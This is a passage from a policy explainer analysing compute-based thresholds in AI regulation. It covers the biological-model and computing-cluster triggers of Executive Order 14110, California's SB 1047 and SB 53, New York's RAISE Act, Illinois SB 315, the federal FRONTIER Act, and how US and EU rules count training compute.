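| Evo 2 (large) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

The small Evo 2 is almost exactly on the threshold. With 7 billion parameters, its training compute is 1.01 × 10^23 operations, but if the developers rounded up from 6.9 billion, it is 0.99 × 10^23 and the model falls below the threshold.

The biological threshold was much stricter than the general one relative to the models of its day. The general threshold was five times GPT-4's training compute. A biological threshold set at five times xTrimoPGLM's compute would have been 3 × 10^24 operations, more than even the large Evo 2 used.

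Officials may have had only American models in mind when they set the biological threshold, though none has confirmed this. The one biological model that Epoch AI names as above the threshold was Chinese, and the order relied on a statute about American industry. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have applied only to people and organisations in the United States or organised under its laws. The threshold of 10^23 may therefore have been just above the largest American biological models, as 10^26 was for language models.

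The threshold also went out of date more slowly than early figures suggested. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for biological models had grown by a factor of eight to ten a year over the previous six years. With more data, it later found that growth for the top protein language models had slowed to a factor of about 3.7 a year since May 2021, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), describe the same slowdown across more than 360 models. A developer using 10^22 FLOP would take about a year to reach the threshold at the older rate and 21 months at the newer one.

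### Does more compute make a biological model more capable?

The evidence for scaling laws is weaker for proteins than for language. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* reports an experiment with more than 300 models, ranging from 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. The researchers found scaling laws both for models that predict the next amino acid and for models that fill in hidden ones. But when they used UniRef, a standard protein database, the first kind showed diminishing returns and the second tended to overfit, meaning it learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. To reduce both problems, the researchers added metagenomic data, which are sequences collected in bulk from places such as soil and seawater.

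*Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) found that loss stopped improving at a similar level in models of very different sizes. The researchers trained a model with only 35 million parameters for one hour on a single H100. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely amino acids that its predictions leave open, was 11.43, compared with 10.98 for Meta's ESM2-15B and 10.81 for xTrimoPGLM. Guessing blindly among twenty amino acids would score 20. An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations in an hour, so xTrimoPGLM used over 160,000 times as much compute for a score about 5% better. The comparison is loose because the paper took the larger models' scores from earlier reports, but the difference in compute is large enough to allow for considerable error.

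However, perplexity may be a poor guide to what a model can do. xTrimoPGLM beat ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks, according to Epoch AI. EvolutionaryScale says that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems, such as placing amino acids that are far apart in a protein's chain at exact positions next to each other. The company sells access to its models, so it has a reason to emphasise the benefits of scale. Brixi and colleagues also found that Evo 2's predictions improved with size.

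Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), the most recent broad assessment, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It concludes that data availability and quality limit progress more than compute does, and adds that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

Evo 2 illustrates how a biological model's risk depends on its training data as well as its compute. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Brixi and colleagues found that the model's predictions showed no correlation with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses, and when they tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were close to random. So a model trained with 22 times the threshold compute was nearly useless for the task that most worries biosecurity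 experts, while a far smaller model trained on viruses might be good at it. In its 2026 survey, Epoch AI counted 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Evo 2's developers warn that further training could undo their precaution. Because they published the model's weights, anyone with suitable data and skills could attempt this, and it might take very little compute.

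A compute threshold is also more likely to catch some model designs than others. The top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into. Epoch AI tracks the two groups separately for this reason. A specialised model can be the best in the world at its task and remain well below the threshold of 10^23 operations.

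### Who can afford 10^23 operations?

At the rental prices assumed earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000 on H100s. Real projects tend to cost more. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) equates 10^23 FLOP with "hundreds of thousands of dollars or more". xTrimoPGLM's developers used older chips at low utilisation, and the training run took about 3 million chip-hours. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost $3 million, compared with $840,000 for the same amount of compute at the H100 rate.

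Unlike the general threshold, the biological threshold of 10^23 operations does not reliably exclude academics. Many companies can train a model with that much compute, and so can a university group with a large grant or a corporate partner. Evo 2, for example, came from a research institute working with Stanford, NVIDIA and others. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models of all kinds above 10^23, with 86 more that might exceed it.

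Epoch AI found that universities build most published biological models, although companies are more prominent among the best-known ones. The order required "companies" to report models, and the proposed rule defined that word broadly enough to include academic institutions and research centres. A biology department may lack the lawyers and security staff that a large AI company can use to answer a government survey about red-team tests and protection of weights. If the department publishes its weights for anyone to download, questions about how it protects them make little sense.

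Most groups still work far below the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. Training the original Evo took two weeks on 64 chips and another two on 128. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* calls this highly resource-intensive, but by the design method it used only about an eighth of the threshold.

### What "primarily" leaves out

The order never defines "primarily" or "biological sequence data". The obvious reading is that more than half of the training data must be sequences. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and gene databases. But most of its data was ordinary text, so Epoch AI concludes that the biological threshold probably did not apply to it.

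The same exemption could cover much more powerful models. Epoch AI gives the example of a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP on about ten trillion tokens. Public databases hold around 7 billion protein sequences. The dataset behind HyPLM-Flash has 2.6 billion sequences containing 659 billion amino acids, or about 250 each. If that average holds, all the known proteins would come to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 18% of the general model's data. The developer would then have used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP on proteins alone, which is 18 times the biological threshold and more than xTrimoPGLM's total training compute, without having to report the model.

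ESM3 also shows that it can be unclear what counts as biological sequence data. EvolutionaryScale trained it on the sequence, structure and function of proteins, after converting the structures into a special alphabet. The model is plainly covered if the converted structures count as sequence data, but if only the amino-acid sequences count, a lawyer could argue that they were a minority of what the model learned from. Such questions would have come up quickly because the threshold was so close to the compute used to train existing models.

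A threshold on the compute spent on biological data, whatever else the model learned, might have been a better test. Developers could calculate that amount because they know the mix of their training data. But the test would also have covered general models whose developers had included a few biological databases for completeness, and it would still have missed small models trained on data about dangerous viruses.

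### What happened to the biological trigger

The Commerce Department never turned the biological threshold into a permanent rule. Its September 2024 proposal applied only to the general threshold, and the department wrote in the Federal Register that it would address biological models in a "separate survey." President Trump revoked the order four months later.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier models has a separate compute threshold for biology. The European Commission's 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models does not cover a model that generates only DNA sequences, however much compute was used to train it, because it cannot generate language, images or video.

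Developers have meanwhile taken few precautions voluntarily. Villalobos and Atanasov found in 2025 that fewer than 3% of the biological models in their dataset had any safeguards, such as filtered training data or limits on access. Epoch AI's 2026 survey found safeguards in 3.2% of models and documented risk assessments for 2.5%. Most of these cases were large general-purpose language models, and only 1.4% of the models built specifically for biology had safeguards. These surveys rely on what developers publish, so they may miss some precautions, and many of the models are probably harmless. But the results suggest that the order's questions about testing and security would have been new to most of the field.

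### What counted as a large computing cluster

The order's other trigger applied to hardware. A cluster had to meet three conditions:

1. Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines in the cluster.
3. Its theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

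The networking condition separates a training cluster from a building full of unrelated servers. During training, each chip works on part of the problem, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so slow connections would leave them idle. For example, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and sending one copy over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 65 seconds. Engineers avoid this delay by splitting the model across many machines and using many links at once, but ordinary office networking, which is often a hundred times slower, would still be too slow.

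The order uses the phrase "transitively connected" because no large cluster has a cable between every pair of machines. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. Without the word "transitively," an owner could have claimed that a huge cluster was a collection of small ones.

### How many chips make 10^20 operations per second?

At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 chips:

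10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

A cluster at the hardware threshold would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds (11.6 days) at full speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40% utilisation. The two thresholds are therefore consistent, since such a cluster could train a reportable model in about a month.

But the order did not say which number format to use. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit, so about 50,500 chips would reach the threshold. Manufacturers also advertise speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. This doubles the speed again and lowers the number of chips to about 25,000. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the highest figure that is relevant to training, but a company that preferred not to report had a reason to choose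 16-bit, since it could then own more chips before reaching the threshold.

xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s shows how much this matters. Its 16-bit capacity was 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second when it began work in July 2024, about 1% below the threshold. At 8 bits it was almost twice the threshold.

A developer could also train a model above 10^26 operations on a much smaller cluster by taking longer. About 33,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can do it in 90 days. This was not a serious gap for American companies, which would still have had to report the model. It was more serious for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because the order's interim test in section 4.2(c) required both a training run above 10^26 operations and a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could have avoided a report by renting a third as many chips for three times as long.

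The cluster trigger did not help catch biological models. At the same utilisation, 33 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 90 days, so a developer can train a reportable biological model on a cluster far below the cluster threshold.

### Why owners had to report their hardware

The order required owners to report a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This duty was broader than the one for models because it applied to individuals and other organisations as well as companies. A cloud provider that trained no models of its own would still have had to report its clusters.

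The Commerce Department applied its defence-industry reasoning to hardware too. It said in the Federal Register that the government also needed to know how many companies had the hardware to develop powerful models. That information would help show what the country could build if it had to, in addition to what it had already built.

A large computing cluster is also harder to hide than a plan to train a large model. A cluster of 100,000 chips takes months to build and draws enough electricity for the local power company to notice. A government that knew where the large clusters were would have some way to check whether companies were reporting all their large training runs. The order does not give this as a reason, but it would explain the request for each cluster's location.

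### The changes proposed in September 2024

The Commerce Department's proposed rule kept the figure of 10^20 and changed most of the other conditions.

| Condition | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single datacenter | No requirement |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
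| A multiplication followed by an addition | Not specified | Counts as two operations |
| When to report | On acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

The proposal excluded sparsity, so owners could no longer calculate the threshold as 25,000 chips. But it did not specify a number format, so the threshold could still be either about 50,500 or about 101,000 H100s.

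The Federal Register notice does not explain the higher networking figure. A100 clusters typically used 200-gigabit links and H100 clusters typically use 400-gigabit links, so the 300-gigabit threshold may have been meant to separate the two generations. Meta's Llama 3 cluster, with 400-gigabit links, would have met either networking threshold. Few owners would have accepted slower links to avoid a report, because their expensive chips would have sat idle more often.

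The draft also listed the topics that the department's follow-up questions had to address, and all of them concerned models. Oddly, the list left out a cluster's location and capacity, the facts the order had told the department to collect. The list was open-ended, so officials could have added them.

### Training across several sites

Dropping the single-datacenter condition was the most important change. Under the order's definition, a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites had nothing to report if it counted 16-bit operations. Each site had a capacity of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, which was below the threshold, although the two together exceeded it by almost a fifth.

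Developers were already training models across several datacenters when Biden signed the order. Google's technical report on Gemini, published weeks later, in December 2023, described training the largest version this way. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked new AI datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training job. What counts as one datacenter is also unclear, since a campus may consist of many buildings with fast connections between them.

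The proposed rule might not have solved the problem. Its summary referred to machines connected by "networking" of over 300 gigabits per second, but the binding text said "data center networking". A company could have argued that a long-distance cable between two cities is not data center networking, so its two sites were still separate clusters. If long-distance links did count, the word "transitively" might have made all of a cloud company's facilities across the country count as one enormous cluster, and the government would have learned little from the company's report about where anyone could train a large model.

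By 2025 some clusters exceeded 10^20 operations per second, however the threshold was interpreted. xAI said it had expanded its cluster to about 200,000 chips, which gives a 16-bit capacity of roughly 2 × 10^20. Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier, which it built for the AI company Anthropic, contained nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. Each chip performs about 667 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a combined capacity of 3.3 × 10^20. But Amazon spread the chips over several datacenters, so the order's original definition might have missed some or all of them.

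Newer chips also make the threshold easier to reach. NVIDIA's B200, the successor to the H100 generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so about 44,000 of them are enough. With 8-bit numbers, about 22,000 are enough.

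## Which later laws and bills reused these numbers, and what did they add?

The American figure of 10^26 lasted longer than the order that introduced it. The Commerce Department used it in an export rule in January 2025, and legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Congress have used it in bills since 2024. None of them changed the figure, but most added a second test based on money, at first the cost of training a model and later how much its developer earned or spent.

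| Law or bill | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Money test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety testing, safeguards against misuse, monitoring after release | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Framework (federal) | 10^26 | None | Export licence for the weights of closed models | Withdrawal announced May 2025, never enforced |
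| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year brings heavier duties | All: reports on new models and on incidents. Large: a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | Close to SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
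| FRONTIER Act (federal) | 10^26 | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Reports from all, audits of large developers, continuing outside assessment of very large ones | Introduced July 2026, in committee in September |

### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored in 2024, would have gone well beyond Biden's reporting rule by requiring developers of the largest models to test them before release, protect them against theft and misuse, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Like Biden's order, it was meant for the next generation of models. Its campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said covered models would be "substantially more powerful than any model that exists today".

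The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* summarises an early version of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that developers could expect to perform about as well. The compute part of that definition had no cost threshold, but legislators later added one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* analyses a later version, in which a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices.

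At the prices assumed earlier ($2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation), $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Any model above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have passed the money test too, so the test would have changed nothing at first. As chips improved, it would have slowly raised the threshold without an amendment to the law. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as in the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of 10^26 FLOP falls from $140 million to $70 million in that time. A developer would then have needed 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million, and 2.9 × 10^26 after another 2.1 years.

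The bill also covered models that someone else had adapted. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a developer would have created a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That much compute costs about $42 million at the same prices, so here too the compute threshold would have determined whether most models were covered.

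SB 1047 also reused the order's hardware number. The bill, archived online in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defines a computing cluster as the order did, except that the machines need not be in a single datacenter.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not people used it in high-risk settings.

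The first objection has some support from biology, where a small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a large one trained without it. That is a reason to add rules for small models, but a weak reason to exempt large ones. The second objection applies better to harms such as hiring discrimination than to those SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, so the setting its developer intended makes little difference.

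### Export controls on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule expanded existing export controls on advanced chips and, according to the Federal Register, added a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the weights. The threshold was again 10^26 operations.

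Anyone who gets a copy of a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training. Executive Order 14110 had only required companies to report how they protected the weights, whereas the new rule would have required a government licence to export them to many destinations. The rule exempted published weights, since foreigners could already download them.

Within 15 months, the government had moved the 10^26 threshold from a questionnaire to a licensing system. Heim and Koessler advise that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. By that reasoning, the government should have chosen a larger figure, or at least explained why 10^26 suited both purposes.

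Companies never had to comply with the rule. Its main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement. Executive Order 14110 had also been revoked, so by the summer of 2025 no federal rule in force used the 10^26 threshold.

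### SB 53: two groups of developers

Newsom signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the country's first frontier AI safety law and describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of it.

SB 53 still selects models by size, so Newsom's first objection applies to it too. Its duties are much lighter than those in SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what precautions they take and to follow what they publish.

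The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one. Every frontier developer must do the following:

- Publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer.
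- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- Let employees who work on safety incidents report serious dangers without retaliation.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model contributes in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

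A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and decide whether to release a model. They must follow it, review it every year and publish the reasons for any material change. They must also summarise their risk assessments in their release reports and, about every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

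An earlier draft, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, placed its safety duties only on "large developers". The final version uses a revenue test to divide developers into two groups. The test doesn't affect whether a model is a frontier model.

The test also determines who can be fined, because only a large developer faces SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law but faces no fine under it. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue a developer of any size.

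Using revenue makes the law easy to apply, since companies already keep accounts. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford to build. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would count as small. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a corporation from escaping the heavier duties by having a subsidiary with little income train the model.

### New York and Illinois

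New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a spending test more like SB 1047's. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the act applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It could also cover a model with compute costs above $5 million if the developer had produced it by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

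Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments aligned the act with SB 53 and replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they also lowered the penalties and set up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

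The new test favours companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up that spent $150 million training its first frontier model would have been a large developer under the original act, but under the amended act it would be an ordinary frontier developer until its annual revenue exceeded $500 million.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an annual independent third-party audit of large developers, which neither of the other two laws requires. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits begin in 2028, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to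 $3 million for later ones.

SB 53 already penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, but California relies largely on the company's reports and its employees to learn of violations. An auditor with access to the company's records could find violations that neither the company nor its employees have disclosed.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that these state laws apply to any frontier developer whose models are available to users in the three states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

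### The FRONTIER Act's two money tests

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill grew out of a draft they had released in June. That draft placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

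The July bill dropped that test. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, though the copy on Trahan's website prints the threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations if anyone took it literally. It then sets two tiers above the ordinary frontier developer:

- A large frontier developer, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
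- A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

Fifty million dollars over three years is less than $17 million a year, so spending will usually decide whether a developer counts as large. The sponsors do not explain in their statements why they changed the test. The new test covers well-funded start-ups that California treats as small. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

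All frontier developers would have to publish reports on new models and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large ones would also have to publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed the framework. Very large ones would need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, with a report at least every six months. The annual audit can't establish that, because a company could fully comply with an inadequate framework.

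The bill's strongest power would apply to developers regardless of their size or finances. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill uses compute as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended, and requires evidence of danger to justify a suspension.

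The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office says that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized". In that case, the same threshold would still apply, because the federal law replacing them also uses it.

In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the wider AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December. The outlook then changed when Democrats won majorities in both houses in the elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse and have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January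 2027.

Another federal bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" by compute alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts the threshold at 10^26 operations.

### A start-up and a large company

Suppose a start-up and a large company each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $280 million. The start-up earned $40 million last year and $90 million over the past three years, and it has spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money on AI development in that time. The large company earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI in three years.

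Both models exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, so SB 1047 would have required both companies to test their models and adopt safeguards.

Under SB 53, the start-up becomes a frontier developer when training begins. It must protect employees who report dangers, and it must report any critical safety incident. It does not need a safety framework. It must publish the short report when it releases the model, but can include it in the technical document that developers often publish anyway. If it never gives outsiders access to the model, it does not have to publish the report.

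The large company must do all of this and also publish a framework and follow it. Its release report must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and it must keep the state informed of any assessments of internal use. Each violation can cost it $1 million. If the large company controlled the start-up, the start-up would have the same duties, because the revenue of the whole group counts.

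The FRONTIER Act would treat the two companies more similarly. The start-up has more than $50 million in three-year revenue and more than $1 billion in spending, so it would count as a large developer and need a framework and an annual audit. If it had spent only $900 million, it would be an ordinary frontier developer, though it could still be fined for failing to publish its report. The large company would count as a very large developer and need continuing outside assessment.

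The result would be reversed for a retailer with $100 billion in annual revenue that trains the same model but has spent only $600 million on AI in three years. California would count it as a large frontier developer because of its retail revenue, while the FRONTIER Act would place it in the lowest tier, below the start-up.

All these laws still apply the compute threshold before considering revenue. If the $20 billion company trained its best model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The start-up would then have duties that the large company did not, despite having a five-hundredth of its annual revenue.

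### Why legislators kept 10^26

By July 2026 a handful of models had passed 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring, so a law meant to cover only future models would have needed a higher threshold. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act explains why it keeps the old number, but SB 53's findings suggest that its purpose had changed. The legislature wanted to track the frontier and warn the public about risks from "the very most advanced" systems. Those include systems already on sale, which a threshold above all existing models would have excluded.

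Covering existing models had also become less controversial. According to the findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. For them, the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. SB 1047, which had the same threshold but stricter duties, had met far more resistance.

Once California had a law, copying its number had practical advantages. A company can use one calculation to check whether three states regulate it, and a governor who wants to avoid conflicting rules has little reason to choose a new figure. Hochul's amendments even replaced New York's own money test to match California's. Legislators could also put off deciding what to do when the number becomes outdated, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both provide for reviews of the threshold.

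In 2023 the gap between 10^26 and existing models kept the burden on companies small. That gap has closed, so small companies now depend heavily on the money tests to exempt them, and they will depend on those tests more as compute gets cheaper. At the rate of improvement used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost about $35 million in a little over four years, which many start-ups could afford. Treating such companies lightly carries a risk that the legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings. Models from smaller developers, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks too, and the legislature may then need to pass another law.

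The later laws also make less use of the fact that a developer knows its compute before training. Executive Order 14110 called for companies to report planned training, but SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register before developing a frontier model, but the registration form covers their addresses, owners and contacts, not what they intend to train.

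## What counts towards the total?

A developer cannot tell whether a model has passed 10^26 operations without knowing which operations to count. Every compute threshold counts pre-training. The laws differ or are unclear on whether to count other work, such as generating synthetic training data, reinforcement learning, failed experiments and later changes by other companies.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model. It uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. It also uses 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, text that an existing model writes for the new one to learn from. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model passes the American threshold only if all three activities count.

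### The American definitions

Executive Order 14110 applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" the threshold. It did not define training or list the activities to include. Pre-training and reinforcement learning both adjust the model's parameters, so both fit the ordinary meaning of "training". Producing synthetic data means running a finished model, which is inference. If inference is excluded, the hypothetical model comes to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. A strict official could have counted the synthetic data too, arguing that the developer used that computing power indirectly to train the new model.

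The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have defined training to include fine-tuning methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from people's judgements. But it applied the threshold to a "training run", and a model may go through several, so it left unclear whether their compute should be added together.

California's SB 53 is more specific, including in its total "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Because reinforcement learning is listed, the hypothetical model's total is again 9 × 10^25. Generating synthetic data is not listed. A regulator could argue that the list only gives examples, and that producing the data was part of the original run. I think the developer has the better argument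 for leaving it out, because the legislature named several kinds of later training but no kind of data preparation.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations", wording as vague as the executive order's. The amended act follows California's SB 53, so the hypothetical model should be treated the same way in both states. The FRONTIER Act borrows California's definition, so it would bring the uncertainty about synthetic data into federal law.

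### Recital 111 and the Commission's guidelines

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes compute used for "the activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

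An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to apply the recital. Developers should generally count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission considered a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly, so it gave examples of what to include and exclude.

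| Activity | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably counts | Counts | Counts under the general rule |
| Producing synthetic data | Unclear | Probably does not count | Counts unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Unclear | Not mentioned | Does not count |
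| Research experiments | Unclear | Not mentioned | Do not count if only people learn from them |
| Safety tests | Unclear | Not mentioned | Do not count |
| Later training by another company | Unclear | May count | Counts, but a one-third rule decides who is responsible |

A developer must count the compute used to produce private synthetic data, including samples it rejects. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to make the selection. But if an experiment in producing synthetic data fails and the developer discards the results, the compute it used doesn't count. The Commission also excludes the compute used to produce publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

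The Commission does not explain why it excludes the compute used to train the parent model, the larger one that a distilled model imitates. If that compute counted, every model distilled from a parent trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed 10^25 FLOP, even one small enough to run on a phone. But leaving it out means the smaller model's total greatly understates the compute that produced its abilities. New York's original act dealt with this by covering some distilled models directly. The EU guidelines still require the developer to count the compute that the parent uses to generate private training data.

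The annex does not name reinforcement learning, but the general rule plainly covers it. The annex does, however, exclude the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's attempts.

Whether training after release counts is less certain. The recital refers to work "prior to deployment", but the guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model, and developers are expected to monitor its total compute for as long as it exists. A developer that released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later added 2 × 10^24 would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and have to notify the Commission. The looser consultation draft would have let a developer's own modifications create a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

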